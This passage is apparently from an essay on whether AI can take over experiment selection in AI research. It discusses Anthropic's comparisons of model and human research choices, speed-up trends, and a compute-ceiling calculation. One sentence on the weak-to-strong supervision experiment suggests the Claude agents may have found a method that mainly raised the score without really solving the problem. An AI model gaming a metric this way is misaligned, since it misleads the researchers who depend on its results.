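Anthropic's main evidence is the comparison of research decisions mentioned earlier, in which Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic already knew the human choices were poor. It took 129 moments from real working sessions in which the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed the model everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the two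 choices. On a separate set of 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The comparison is still useful for measuring change because every model faced the same moments. The best score rose by 13 percentage points in five months. But the comparison doesn't show that AI had overtaken Anthropic's researchers at choosing the next step. In April 2026, AI could often spot a better step when a person had chosen a bad one, but it rarely improved on a good one.

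In another experiment at Anthropic, AI did more of the project. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, so the agents may have found a method that mainly raised the score.

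A more direct way to test whether AI can choose experiments would be to give AI systems and human experts the same open-ended research tasks, then have the same coding agent run the experiments each one picked. That would separate skill in choosing experiments from skill in carrying them out. The score could be how much compute each one's experiments needed to reach a given result.

A win for AI in such a test would weaken the cost disease argument, because choosing the next experiment is the standard example of a human-only task. An AI that chose experiments well would ease the shortage of chips as well as the shortage of people. Under Greenblatt's rule, a laboratory that used all its experiment compute twice as efficiently would progress about 1.37 times as fast, even if nothing else changed.

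Even a clear win would leave open whether AI could do the same in a company's own research:

- The people running the test would choose the questions. Deciding that a question deserves a month of a team's time is a different skill from investigating it efficiently.
- The tasks would have to be fairly short. In a real project, a poor choice may not show up until a training run ends three months later, so there are few chances to learn from mistakes.
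- Using a fixed coding agent also removes what an expert learns by handling the code. An engineer who notices that a result looks odd and traces it to a bug is using judgement that this set-up may not measure.
- Recruited experts would be working on someone else's problems. Researchers at an AI company know which ideas their colleagues have already tried, including many that nobody has published.

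The missing company knowledge could favour either AI or people. An AI system with access to every internal document might gain more from it than a person who remembers a fraction of them. The long delays are a more serious gap, because neither AI nor the people training it get many examples of decisions that take months to judge.

The set of human tasks seems to be shrinking, and quite fast for tasks whose results can be scored. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Favaro and Clark caution that the size of these gains depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

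The ceiling could rise a lot even if AI takes over only part of what people call taste. Suppose that people must still do 10% of research tasks, and that half of these are choosing experiments to answer a question somebody has already picked. Handing that half to AI would raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 100 to 400 times the unaided team's output. People would keep the other half, such as picking the questions, deciding what counts as a good answer, and approving the runs that are too expensive to repeat. The agents in the weak-supervision project didn't have to do any of these.
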